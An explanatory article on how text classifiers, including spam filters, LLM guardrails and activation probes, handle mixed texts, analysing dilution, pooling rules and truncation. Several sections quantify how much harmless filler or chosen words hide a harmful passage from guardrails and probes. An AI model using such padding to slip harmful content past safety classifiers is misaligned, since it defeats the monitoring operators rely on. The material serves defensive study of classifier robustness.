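# How text classifiers respond to mixtures of adversarial or out-of-genre excerpts

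## What is a mixed text, and what does a classifier do with it?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. For example, a 400-word email might advertise cut-price watches in its first 200 words and reproduce a newspaper article about a flood in the rest. If the two parts came separately, the advertisement would go to the spam folder and the article to the inbox. A spam filter cannot split the email between them, so it assigns one category to all 400 words.

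An email like this is a mixed text, meaning a single input whose passages differ in source, purpose or genre. A passage is any contiguous piece of the input; many papers call it a segment or a chunk. The advertisement is the target passage, the part the filter is meant to catch. It supplies half of the words, so its target share is one half. Most mixed texts are harmless, such as a reply with ten earlier emails beneath it or a recipe page with two hundred comments. Companies routinely run classifiers on mixed texts: spam filters, moderation tools that look for abuse, detectors of machine-written text, and guardrails, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content.

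### From labelled examples to a verdict

Programmers can write a classifier's rules by hand, but such rules break easily when the material changes. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe the usual alternative, supervised learning. People gather a training set of texts and attach the correct category to each. A learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the program so as to reduce its errors on those texts. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, the program first reduces a text to a few features, for instance how many words from a list of praising words occur in it. Every feature x has a weight w, and the program adds up the weighted evidence together with a constant b:

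z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then maps the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the text is more likely to belong to the class the classifier is meant to detect.

The weights depend entirely on the training examples. Jurafsky and Martin show a single learning step in which two weights start at zero and the algorithm processes one favourable film review containing three praising words and two disparaging ones. The weight for praising words rises to 0.15 and the weight for disparaging words to 0.10. After this one example, disparaging words count in a film's favour, and their weight will fall below zero only with further reviews, including hostile ones.

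Another review in the same chapter is itself a small mixture. It first calls the film hokey and the writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music. With the textbook's illustrative weights, z is 0.833 and the score is 0.70, so the model classifies the review as positive. Adding text can change this score even if the original review stays intact. One more disparaging word would lower z to about −4.2 and the score to below 0.02. Adding 66 words that contain no opinion and none of the other features the model counts would instead raise the score to 0.79, because the model also has a positive weight on length.

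Modern guardrails are much larger, but they also decide by comparing numbers. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) examined six that compute one number for "unsafe" and another for "safe", then return the answer with the larger number.

When a classifier produces a single score, someone has to choose the threshold above which an input is flagged. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page for developers, gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. A threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when spam is very rare.

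The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Classification*, on spam filtering, presents it as a line on a graph separating two groups of inputs. Jurafsky and Martin instead use the term for the 0.5 cut-off itself. The idea of a boundary between inputs also applies to texts, although there is no graph to look at. If we delete the watch advertisement from the email one word at a time and the verdict flips at some deletion, the boundary lies between the versions just before and after that deletion.

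Two rates describe how well a filter performs at a given threshold. The example below uses invented counts for a filter that has processed 1,000 emails.

| | Email contains an advertisement | Email is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 18 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 882 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Recall is the fraction of inputs containing a target that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that it flags, here 18 out of 900, or 2%. Google uses the same two formulas. Raising the threshold can't increase the number of flagged emails, so neither rate can rise. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to balance missed advertisements against lost letters. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show this trade-off. A filter that flagged nothing would be right about 900 of these 1,000 emails but have a recall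 of zero.

Recall also depends on the test inputs. If the 100 advertisements in the table contained no other text, the 80% recall may not hold for advertisements combined with a newspaper article.

### Four kinds of mixture

The simplest mixed text is a target passage surrounded by harmless filler, such as an abusive comment under a recipe or a threat at the bottom of a long email thread about a parking space. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, name social media threads, community forums and large documents as places where harmful sentences appear among harmless ones. For their tests, they joined randomly chosen harmful and harmless sentences. This let them change one factor at a time, but the resulting texts lacked the coherence of a real thread. Chen and colleagues instead placed short labelled texts among sentences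 from Wikipedia and used 15 guardrails to classify each input as a whole as safe or unsafe. Recall was on average 50 percentage points lower for inputs of 32,768 words than for inputs of 256 words, though every unsafe input still contained its harmful text in full. A drop in the overall score because the target makes up a smaller share of the text is called dilution.

Surrounding text is a misleading passage, rather than filler, when somebody picks it for its effect on the classifier. For example, a spammer might add a paragraph in the style of office correspondence, or a job applicant might paste the wording of the vacancy into the foot of a CV in white type to influence the screening software. The newspaper article in the watch email could be either. It is filler if the spammer used the first article he found, but a misleading passage if he tried twenty and kept the one that got through.

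Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave an early demonstration using programs that answer questions about a paragraph, not classifiers. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a program correctly found John Elway in the paragraph. Then the researchers appended a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the program answered "Jeff Dean". Adding one such sentence, picked at random from those that human checkers had approved, lowered that program's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 80.0 to 46.9. People's scores on the same kind of paragraph fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

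Out-of-genre text is text of a kind that is absent from the classifier's training data or rare in it. It can cause errors even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. If someone forwards a knitting pattern to a friend, for example, a filter trained on office email receives several hundred words of "k2tog, yo, p1", which may resemble the garbled spelling of spam more than any of the filter's harmless examples. A pasted server log or a page of Middle English could cause the same problem. The classifier may flag harmless text or miss harmful text, since weights fitted to one kind of writing won't necessarily suit another. Ghorbanpour and Fraser remark that smaller classifiers are effective after training on labelled data but struggle outside its domain, though they cite earlier work for this and do not test it themselves.

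In the last kind of mixed text, the label depends on several passages together, and no single passage is the target. For example, one comment in a thread might mention the street where a woman lives, another the hours when she is at work, and a third that her back door does not lock. A moderator might let any one of these comments stand and still remove the thread. *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, by Foulds and Frank, illustrates the structure with photographs. A picture with sand and no water is a desert, one with water and no sand is an ocean, and one with both is a beach. The parts can also be alike, as in an example from the 2016 survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, where one car on a road is no evidence of a traffic jam but a great many cars are.

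Real inputs often combine these. A long thread can dilute an abusive comment and also contain a pasted contract in a style absent from the filter's training data.

### The correct verdict depends on the task

We can't say whether a classifier has mislabeled the watch email until someone has said what the filter is for. In discussing errors so far, we have assumed that the right answer for a mixture is known.

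The research field that has thought about this most carefully is multi-instance learning, which deals with examples that are collections of parts and carry one label for the whole collection. Foulds and Frank mention documents split into passages as one application. Their starting point is what the field calls the standard assumption, that a collection X is positive if and only if at least one of its parts is. If g(Xᵢ) is true when part i is positive, then

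X is positive ⇔ g(X₁) or g(X₂) or … or g(Xₙ)

"Contains any abuse" is a task of this form, but "is mostly machine-written" is not, because its label depends on a proportion. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018), which predicts patient outcomes from heartbeat recordings, similarly assumes that positive and negative collections differ in their percentage of positive parts, so a single positive part does not determine the label. *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (2003) covers tasks that require at least one part of each of several kinds, as in the beach example, or some minimum number of each.

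Suppose a person writes 900 words of a 1,000-word forum post and a language model writes the other 100, which are abusive. The post contains abuse, but it is not mostly machine-written. If the person then adds 1,500 words of harmless machine-written text, the post still contains abuse, but it is now mostly machine-written, since the model wrote 1,600 of the 2,500 words.

Whether dilution causes a classifier to fail depends on the task's rule for labeling mixed texts. Under an "any" rule, adding harmless text cannot make a correct "yes" incorrect, so a filter that switches to "no" after the addition has made a mistake. Under a "mostly" rule, the correct answer depends on the proportions, so a detector whose score stays the same whatever the mix is faulty.

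The subject matter alone does not reveal which rule applies. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2014) compares two similar tasks. If one paragraph of a biomedical article bears on a particular gene category, the whole article counts as relevant to that category. Most social websites have a page about security settings, but it would be wrong to classify those websites as "security". Foulds and Frank point out that the standard assumption is asymmetric, so swapping the positive and negative labels changes its meaning. If any abusive passage makes a thread abusive, the thread is clean only when every passage is clean, and a filter that passed threads for containing some clean passage would be useless.

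Foulds and Frank also complain that researchers often fail to state which assumption they use. Something similar can happen with a spam filter. Whoever labels the watch email for the training set must call it spam or not spam, and so chooses, perhaps without noticing, between the rules "contains an advertisement" and "is mainly an advertisement". (At exactly 200 words out of 400, even the "mainly" rule needs a tie-break.) The classifier has a built-in way of pooling, or combining the evidence from all the passages into one score, and this may not match the labeller's rule.

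### How mixing differs from changing words

Most research on fooling text classifiers concerns small edits within a single passage. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks of this sort, generated by twelve methods. In one example, a classifier rates "the acting is amateurish" as negative. When the last word is misspelled as "amateirish", the classifier rates the sentence as positive, with higher confidence than before.

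Such attacks are constrained because an edit that goes too far changes what the text means. Another method in the same collection replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", which flipped the verdict only because it made the sentence a compliment. Asthana and colleagues showed altered texts to human judges, who found that the original label still held for about 81% of the abusive comments but only about half of the texts labelled for sentiment. Attackers therefore change as little as they can. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, cite one leading method that changes at most 16% of a text, and closer to 1% on some datasets.

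A mixture leaves the target passage unchanged. Any reader who reaches the abusive comment will understand it, even if the added text makes up 99% of the input. According to Jia and Liang, small edits that preserve the meaning exploit oversensitivity, since the program reacts to a change that should not matter. Their added sentences instead exploit what they call overstability, where the program fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

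A defence against edits can therefore fail on mixtures. Rusert and Srinivasan's method draws 100 random samples from a text, each with 30% of its sentences or words, classifies every sample and takes a majority vote. It works well against edits because it relies on most of the text being untouched. After one attack cut a film-review classifier's accuracy from 91% to 1%, the method brought it back to 78%. But if the task is to find any abuse, and a long thread contains a single abusive sentence, that sentence will appear in only about 30 of the 100 samples when sampling is by sentence. Even if the classifier judges every sample correctly, the vote will label the thread harmless by about 70 to 30.

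## How are many passages turned into one score?

A majority vote over samples is one way to combine evidence from different parts of a text. Most classifiers instead compute a number for each word or token (a word or word fragment that language models process as a unit) and pool the numbers arithmetically. The pooling rule largely determines how much filler it takes to hide a target passage.

### A sum with one term per word

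Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that starts from how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out the derivation. Let P(spam) be the fraction of all email that is spam, and P(w | spam) the probability that a spam email contains the word w. The method assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. This is the naive part, since "New" and "York" plainly do not. Under that assumption the probability of a set of words is the product of their separate probabilities, so the odds that an email is spam are

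P(spam | email) / P(legit | email) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × [P(w₁ | spam) / P(w₁ | legit)] × … × [P(wₙ | spam) / P(wₙ | legit)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legit)]

The first term depends only on how common spam is. Each word then adds one term, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter compares the total with a threshold.

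Some invented frequencies show what this does to the watch email. Suppose half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero. "Watches" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, so it contributes log 20, or about 3.0. "Flood", "river" and "council" each occur in 0.05% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, so each contributes log ¼, or about −1.4. The total is 3.0 with "watches" alone, 0.2 after adding "flood" and "river", and −1.2 after adding "council", although the advertisement hasn't changed. The independence assumption makes this worse, because reports of floods usually mention rivers. "Flood" and "river" are therefore largely one piece of evidence, but the filter counts each in full.

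Logistic regression, which Lowd and Meek call maximum entropy, has the same additive form as naive Bayes. In the film-review example, the weighted sum z is the log-odds that the review is favourable. Naive Bayes derives each word's weight from that word's own frequencies, whereas logistic regression fits all the weights together to predict the labels and can therefore divide the weight among "flood", "river" and "council". After training, both methods have a fixed list of weights and a threshold, so a word with a negative weight lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the email contains.

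### Sum, mean and maximum

The same small example will do for all the pooling rules. A text contains one target passage that scores +6 and n filler passages of equal length that score −2 each. The threshold is 0. For N = n + 1 passages with scores s₁ to s_N, the three simplest rules are

sum = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N = 6 − 2n

mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N = −2 + 8/(n + 1)

maximum = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N) = 6

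The sum and the mean both reach the threshold at n = 3. The sum has no lower limit, so enough filler will take it below any threshold. The mean depends only on the target share. If the target makes up a fraction p of the text, the mean is 8p − 2, which is zero at p = 25%. The maximum is 6 whether the target share is one in four or one in a million.

These rules suit different tasks. An "any" task requires a score that exceeds the threshold exactly when the text contains at least one target. The maximum meets this requirement if every passage's own score is on the correct side of the threshold. For a "mostly" task, the maximum would be a poor choice and something like the mean would be reasonable.

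### The mean levels off

As n grows, the term 8/(n + 1) shrinks towards zero and the mean approaches −2, the filler's average. The mean never goes below −2, so with a threshold of −3, no amount of this filler could hide the target.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, observed this in a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes for each token). They used the probe to detect harmful requests, averaging its scores over the prompt. When they appended eight harmless sentences to the harmful prompts, the probe flagged only 6% of them. They then lowered the threshold to −18, the value at which the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. With this threshold, it flagged every harmful prompt they tried, with up to 256 sentences appended, because the average levelled off near 0.

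In the worked example, a threshold of −3 would also flag a text made up entirely of filler, which scores −2. Bosco and Srinivasan could lower their threshold to −18 because their benign prompts clustered around −24, well below the level of the filler. If the filler also scores about 0 by itself, the probe would flag a long, bland, harmless message made of similar sentences. The 1% figure applies only to messages like the benign prompts used to set the threshold. Lowering the threshold therefore adds few false alarms only when the filler scores higher than the harmless texts the classifier normally processes. Bosco and Srinivasan also note that an attacker could write filler with strongly negative scores and pull the average below −18.

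### Averages over a window

A compromise between the mean and the maximum is to average over a short stretch, slide the stretch along the text and keep the highest average. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, call this the maximum of rolling means. For a window of T consecutive scores,

score = maxᵢ (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊T₋₁) / T

They used windows of 40 tokens. Similar methods already existed in text classification. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites neural networks from 2011 and 2014 that pooled over local windows.

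Filler can dilute the target inside a window, but filler outside the window has no effect. In the worked example, a window of two passages always gives (6 − 2)/2 = 2, however long the text is. A window of four gives 0, and a wider one gives a negative score, so the target is missed. The result therefore depends on the target's length relative to the window, not on its share of the whole text. A single word with an extremely high score also distorts the result less than it would under the plain maximum, because it is averaged with the 39 other words in its window.

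Kramár and colleagues describe a related rule, the exponential moving average, which reduces the influence of earlier tokens step by step instead of cutting them off:

Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0; score = maxⱼ Eⱼ

With α = 0.5, the value they used, the target in our example gives 3 if it comes first and 2 if it follows a long run of filler. So the target's position makes a small difference, but the amount of text after it doesn't change the result.

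### Softmax weighting

Instead of choosing one passage or window, a rule can average all the passages and give the high-scoring ones more weight. The usual tool is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / [exp(τs₁) + … + exp(τs_N)]

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N

The temperature factor τ sets how much extra weight high scores get. At τ = 0 the rule gives the ordinary mean, and as τ grows the result approaches the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues instead divide the scores by a temperature of 5, which is equivalent to τ = 0.2.

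With τ = 1, the target's weight is e⁶/e⁻² = e⁸, or about 2,981, times the weight of one filler passage. The score reaches zero when 6e⁶ = 2n·e⁻², which gives n = 3e⁸ ≈ 8,943 filler passages. This is far more than it takes to bring the mean to zero. The table gives the score of the example text under each rule.

| Pooling rule | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
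| Sum | 0 | −14 | −194 | −1,994 | −19,994 |
| Mean | 0 | −1.27 | −1.92 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.2 | 2.98 | 0.65 | −1.62 | −1.96 | −2.00 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 5.99 | 5.97 | 5.74 | 3.99 | −0.16 |
| Rolling mean, two passages | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Bosco and Srinivasan propose softmax weighting as the remedy for dilution, under the name "harm-weighted pool", and describe it as "dilution-invariant by construction". The algebra doesn't support "by construction". If the target scores g points more than the filler, its weight is

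w = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−τg))

This stays close to 1 only while n is much smaller than e^(τg). When the two are equal, the filler has half the weight. The protection therefore depends on the size of the gap, which was large in the paper's data. The pooled score held at 57 through 256 appended sentences, while the plain average of the padded prompts settled near 0. If τ was 1 and the filler tokens scored about 0, the filler would need more than 10²⁴ tokens to take half the weight, far more than any real email contains. But with the same τ, a probe whose harmful and harmless tokens differ by only 5 points would give half the weight to filler after about 150 tokens.

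The two methods also differ in which filler hides the target best. Under the mean, a single passage scoring −10 is enough to hide our target. Under softmax weighting with τ = 1, it would take about 5.3 million such passages, because a very low score also means a tiny weight. The most efficient filler under this weighting is mildly harmless text scoring −1, of which about 6,580 passages are enough.

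When the gap between scores is large enough, softmax gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring token, whether or not that token is relevant to the task. *SSA* (2025), a paper on the softmax inside language models, describes this as a defect. In a classifier, it means that one harmless token with an exceptionally high score can determine the result, as it can under the maximum.

### Attention pooling and MultiMax

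In softmax weighting, one number serves both as the evidence and as the measure of how much the evidence should count. Attention pooling separates the two. For each token with activation aⱼ, the probe computes an attention score q·aⱼ and an evidence score v·aⱼ, where q and v are lists of numbers learned in training and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The rule is

score = Σⱼ wⱼ(v·aⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(q·aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·aₖ)

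Some versions have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.

This rule's response to a small target share depends on whether the target also gets a high attention score. If the target's attention score exceeds the filler's by d, the total in the worked example reaches zero at n = 3eᵈ filler passages. With d = 0, the rule is the mean again, and three filler passages hide the target. With d = 4, it takes 164. With d = −2, where the filler has the higher attention score, one is enough. McKenzie and colleagues show a case like this last one, in which the word "jammer" had a high evidence score for a risky request, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention scores, and the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

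MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the averaging. Each head h has its own evidence vector vₕ, takes the highest value anywhere in the text, and the rule adds the heads together:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. The target's share of the text does not enter the formula. Unlike a single maximum, the formula can also draw on several passages, because different heads can take their maxima from different places. In the thread that reveals a woman's street, her working hours and her broken lock, a different head could respond to each comment and the sum would include all three, though trained heads may not divide the work this way.

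Kramár and colleagues also combined attention with windows. For a window of w tokens ending at position t, with unnormalised attention weights uⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ),

score = maxₜ [Σ uⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σ uⱼ], with both sums over the w tokens of the window

Ordinary attention pooling divides by a total over the whole text, so distant filler takes weight from the target. Here the total covers only the tokens in the window, which excludes distant filler. The default window was ten tokens.

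Taking a maximum protects the target only if no later step in the classifier subtracts from its score. *More Is Never Less* (2026) examined this in malware classifiers, which combine evidence from a program's features much as a spam filter combines evidence from words. With sum pooling, an attacker can add harmless features that lower the internal values indicating malware and raise those indicating a benign program. With a maximum, added features can't lower any pooled value, because each value keeps its strongest feature. They can still raise the values that indicate a benign program, though, and later layers may subtract those. If a text classifier scored a text as its highest "abusive" value minus its highest "friendly" value, adding one passage with a friendliness of 7 would lower a target's score from 6 to −1. MultiMax avoids this because it only adds.

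### What the maximum costs

The maximum never loses a target through dilution, but a harmless text gets another chance to cross the threshold with every passage. If each passage has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in N passages is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.1%, the formula gives 9.5% for 100 passages and 63% for 1,000. So a filter that wrongly flags one short comment in a thousand would flag most harmless threads of a thousand comments. But real passages aren't independent. Comments in one thread share a topic and often authors, so false alarms tend to cluster in a few texts, and at the same p the share of texts affected is smaller than the formula gives. Overlapping windows are also far from independent, because neighbouring ones contain nearly the same tokens.

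An operator can raise the threshold to compensate. To bring the false-positive rate for a 1,000-passage text back down to 0.1%, the rate per passage has to be about one in a million. If harmless scores in our example follow a bell curve around −2 with a standard deviation of 0.65, roughly 0.1% of them exceed 0, and the threshold has to rise from 0 to about 1.1. The filter still catches the target at +6, but it misses weaker ones. It would flag an abusive comment scoring +1 if the comment arrived alone, but would miss it in the long thread.

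For a fair comparison, the mean's threshold should also vary with length. Averages over many passages vary less, so the threshold for N passages can drop to −2 + 2/√N while the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%. The text containing our target averages −2 + 8/N. This equals the threshold at N = 16, and in longer texts the mean misses the target more often than it finds it. Adjusting the threshold extends the mean's range from three filler passages to about fifteen, compared with thousands for the maximum.

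When the evidence is spread thinly, the mean instead does better than the maximum. Suppose all 100 passages of a text score about −1 instead of −2, with the same random variation, so that each is slightly suspicious but none is alarming. The mean, with its threshold at −1.8, flags nearly every such text, while the maximum, with its threshold raised for 100 passages, flags about 28% of them. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean pooling did better than the maximum, and they suggest a similar explanation, that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens.

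Softmax weighting has the same drawback to some degree. If filler scores are normally distributed around −2 with standard deviation σ, then at τ = 1 the softmax-weighted score of a long text made only of filler settles at −2 + σ² rather than −2, because passages that happen to score high get extra weight. Once σ exceeds about 1.4, a long enough harmless text scores above zero. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on long prompts, mean and attention pooling missed most attacks, and some of the hard-maximum probes flagged many harmless texts.

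### Truncation

Every rule so far assumes that the classifier processes the whole text. Many programs have a maximum input length and discard whatever exceeds it. If a program keeps the first L passages, its effective rule is

score = pool(s₁, …, s_L)

and everything after position L has a weight of exactly zero. Nobody chose this as a way to weigh evidence, but it overrides whatever rule somebody did choose. Suppose the program keeps ten passages and the target comes eleventh. The mean is −2 and so is the maximum.

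Truncation makes the result depend on the order of the passages. If a filter keeps only the first 400 words and the watch advertisement comes first, newspaper text after the 400th word cannot dilute it. If a 400-word article comes first, the filter never sees the advertisement. A filter that keeps the end of the text instead can miss an advertisement at the beginning. A test that always puts the target in the first few lines would not reveal this problem. In a test with random positions, the misses could look like dilution, because a longer text is more likely to have its target beyond the cut. Chen and colleagues therefore list context-window limits among the effects of length itself, which they treat separately from dilution.

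### Classifiers without passage scores

Most current guardrails are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They process the entire input together, rather than scoring each passage separately and then averaging the scores or taking the maximum. But each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which closely resemble attention pooling. For a given token, a head computes a number for each token available to it, converts these numbers into softmax weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the information stored at those tokens.

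Chen and colleagues measured attention from the final token of the input, where a guardrail computes its numbers for "safe" and "unsafe". They divided that attention into three shares: the harmful text, the filler around it, and the rest, mainly the fixed instructions that accompany every input. The shares sum to one, so when the filler's share grows, at least one of the others must shrink. In the six guardrails they examined, most of the filler's gain came from the harmful text's share.

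Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this has to happen eventually. Let δ be the difference between the largest and the smallest number entering the softmax, and θ the temperature that divides them. With n tokens, the largest possible numerator is exp(M/θ), where M is the highest number, and the denominator is at least n·exp(m/θ), where m is the lowest. So every token's weight satisfies

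weight ≤ (1/n) · exp(δ/θ)

If δ has a fixed upper limit, every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The paper also shows that such a limit exists in transformers with a finite vocabulary. In a small demonstration, one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its weights concentrated sharply on the right item at that size, but spread out as the number of items was repeatedly doubled.

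How soon the limit matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.69. Since e^5.69 is about 296, a head with that spread can give no token more than 7.4% of its attention in such a file at a temperature of 1. The widest spread in any head was 14.78. For that head, the bound exceeds 100% until the text reaches about 2.6 million tokens, so some heads could in principle stay focused on a single token through a very long document.

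A classifier can still detect a target that receives small attention weights. A token's value may be large enough to offset its small weight, several target tokens can add up, and an early layer can copy the important information to other positions before a later layer pools it. The bound applies only to the attention weights, while the verdict depends on dozens of layers. Still, an "any" task requires what Veličković and colleagues call a sharp function, one whose output depends on a fixed number of items however many there are. The maximum is sharp, unlike the average. They prove that a softmax with bounded inputs cannot stay sharp as the number of items keeps growing.

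The worked example also assumed that the target scores +6 whatever text surrounds it. In GPT-style models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so text added after the target doesn't change a probe's scores for the target and can dilute them only through pooling. Text placed before the target can change the +6. In BERT-style models, each token's activations can depend on the whole input, so text on either side can change it.

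## How much harmless text does it take to hide a bad passage?

For a filter that adds up word weights, the number of harmless words needed is the gap between the spam's score and the threshold, divided by the amount each added word lowers the score. Lowd and Meek measured both quantities in 2005 on Hotmail messages that volunteers had received and labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (logistic regression), on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May.

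They set each threshold so that the filter flagged 10% of legitimate mail, though some of these errors come from users who mislabelled their mail or defined spam differently. The researchers also briefly tried 5% and found both filters easier to fool, probably because a lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, which leaves blocked spam with a smaller margin above it. If so, a filter that hardly ever flagged legitimate mail would be easier to fool than the figures below suggest.

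To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, a word with a weight of −0.01 removes 1% of that margin, and a list of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam into the inbox.

### Which words hide spam

The table shows how many words must be added to get the median blocked spam message through the filter. The ranges come from drawing the words from different collections of English text.

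| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| By sending a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| By sending over 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

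The counts for the guessed words are extrapolated from the typical weight of a word in each list, and some exceed the number of words in the list.

Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look more like spam to the filters. On average, 132 of these words would double the median spam's margin above the naive Bayes threshold. Spammers had already been padding their messages with random words, so by 2004 the filters had learned to treat an out-of-place dictionary word as a mild sign of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of such attacks, reports the same effect from its author's work in 2004.

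Very common words help a little, but they are inefficient. A word like "people" occurs in spam about as often as in other mail, so its weight is close to zero. Words from Reuters news articles have an average weight of about −0.0007 in the naive Bayes filter.

The better method ranked words by how much more frequent they are in ordinary English than in spam. Lowd and Meek took the spam from a public archive and the English from old newswire, the British National Corpus and posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. This ranking is close to the calculation a naive Bayes filter performs in training, so a spammer can use it to estimate the filter's weights without access to the filter. With newswire from 1987, 112 words were enough to get the median spam past naive Bayes. Against a maximum entropy filter, the same newswire was the worst source, at 735 words. That filter fits all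 its weights together, so a word's frequencies alone are probably a poorer guide to its weight.

A list of 112 unconnected words would be easy to spot. Lowd and Meek point out that the spammer could instead search the web for paragraphs containing many of the right words, which would make the padded email a mixed text of the kind discussed here.

### The more accurate filter had more exploitable weights

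At the same false-positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Its weights were also much more extreme, with the most negative at −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Two words weighted −0.63 would get the median spam past the maximum entropy filter, while it would take at least eight words to get it past naive Bayes. The average negative weight was about −0.02 in both filters.

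The training methods probably explain the difference. Unlike naive Bayes, logistic regression keeps increasing a weight as long as this reduces errors on the training set, so it can rely heavily on a few informative words. This helps with ordinary mail, but it also lets a few words cancel most of the evidence in a spam email. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, an attacker needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

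A spammer can exploit extreme weights only if he can find the words that carry them. When he had to guess, naive Bayes was easier to fool overall, since every source of English gave a list that worked with fewer than 300 words. When he could send test messages and learn their verdicts, maximum entropy was easier to fool, taking 9 words compared with 29 for naive Bayes. According to Virus Bulletin, a mail provider can stop this second attack simply by withholding feedback such as non-delivery reports. The spammer could still use guessed lists, which require no feedback.

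### Splicing spam with real mail

A spammer can also paste in part of a genuine email instead of choosing individual words to add. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, tested filters on about half a million spam messages and a similar number of legitimate ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, report that Webb's team combined spam with portions of legitimate messages. Some of these "camouflaged" messages contained twice as much spam as legitimate text and others half as much, so spam made up about two thirds or one third of the text.

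All four filters were up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail, but only 50% to 75% accurate on the camouflaged messages. How bad this is depends on what the test contained. If it contained only camouflaged spam, accuracy equals recall, so the filters still caught at least half of it. If half the messages were legitimate, a filter could score 50% without catching any spam.

Either way, the harmless text was at most twice as long as the spam. Nobody had to work out which words the filters counted as signs of legitimate mail, because real correspondence already contains many of them.

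### What retraining achieved

Both teams then trained the filters on examples of the attack. Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they padded each spam message with words picked at random from a list of 1,000 good words, stopping once the message got past the filter. If 100 words were not enough, they kept the original message. They added many copies of this half to the training data, retrained the filters and tested them on the other half.

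Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and maximum entropy blocked 99.9% less when the spam was padded from the lists that took the most test messages to compile. After retraining, the amount of padded spam each filter blocked was within 1.4% of the amount of unpadded spam it had originally blocked. Both filters also did slightly better than before on unpadded spam.

This result is encouraging but narrow, because the spammer in the experiment keeps using the same 1,000 words after the filter has learned them. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They also picked the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data, which may make the outcome look slightly better than it is.

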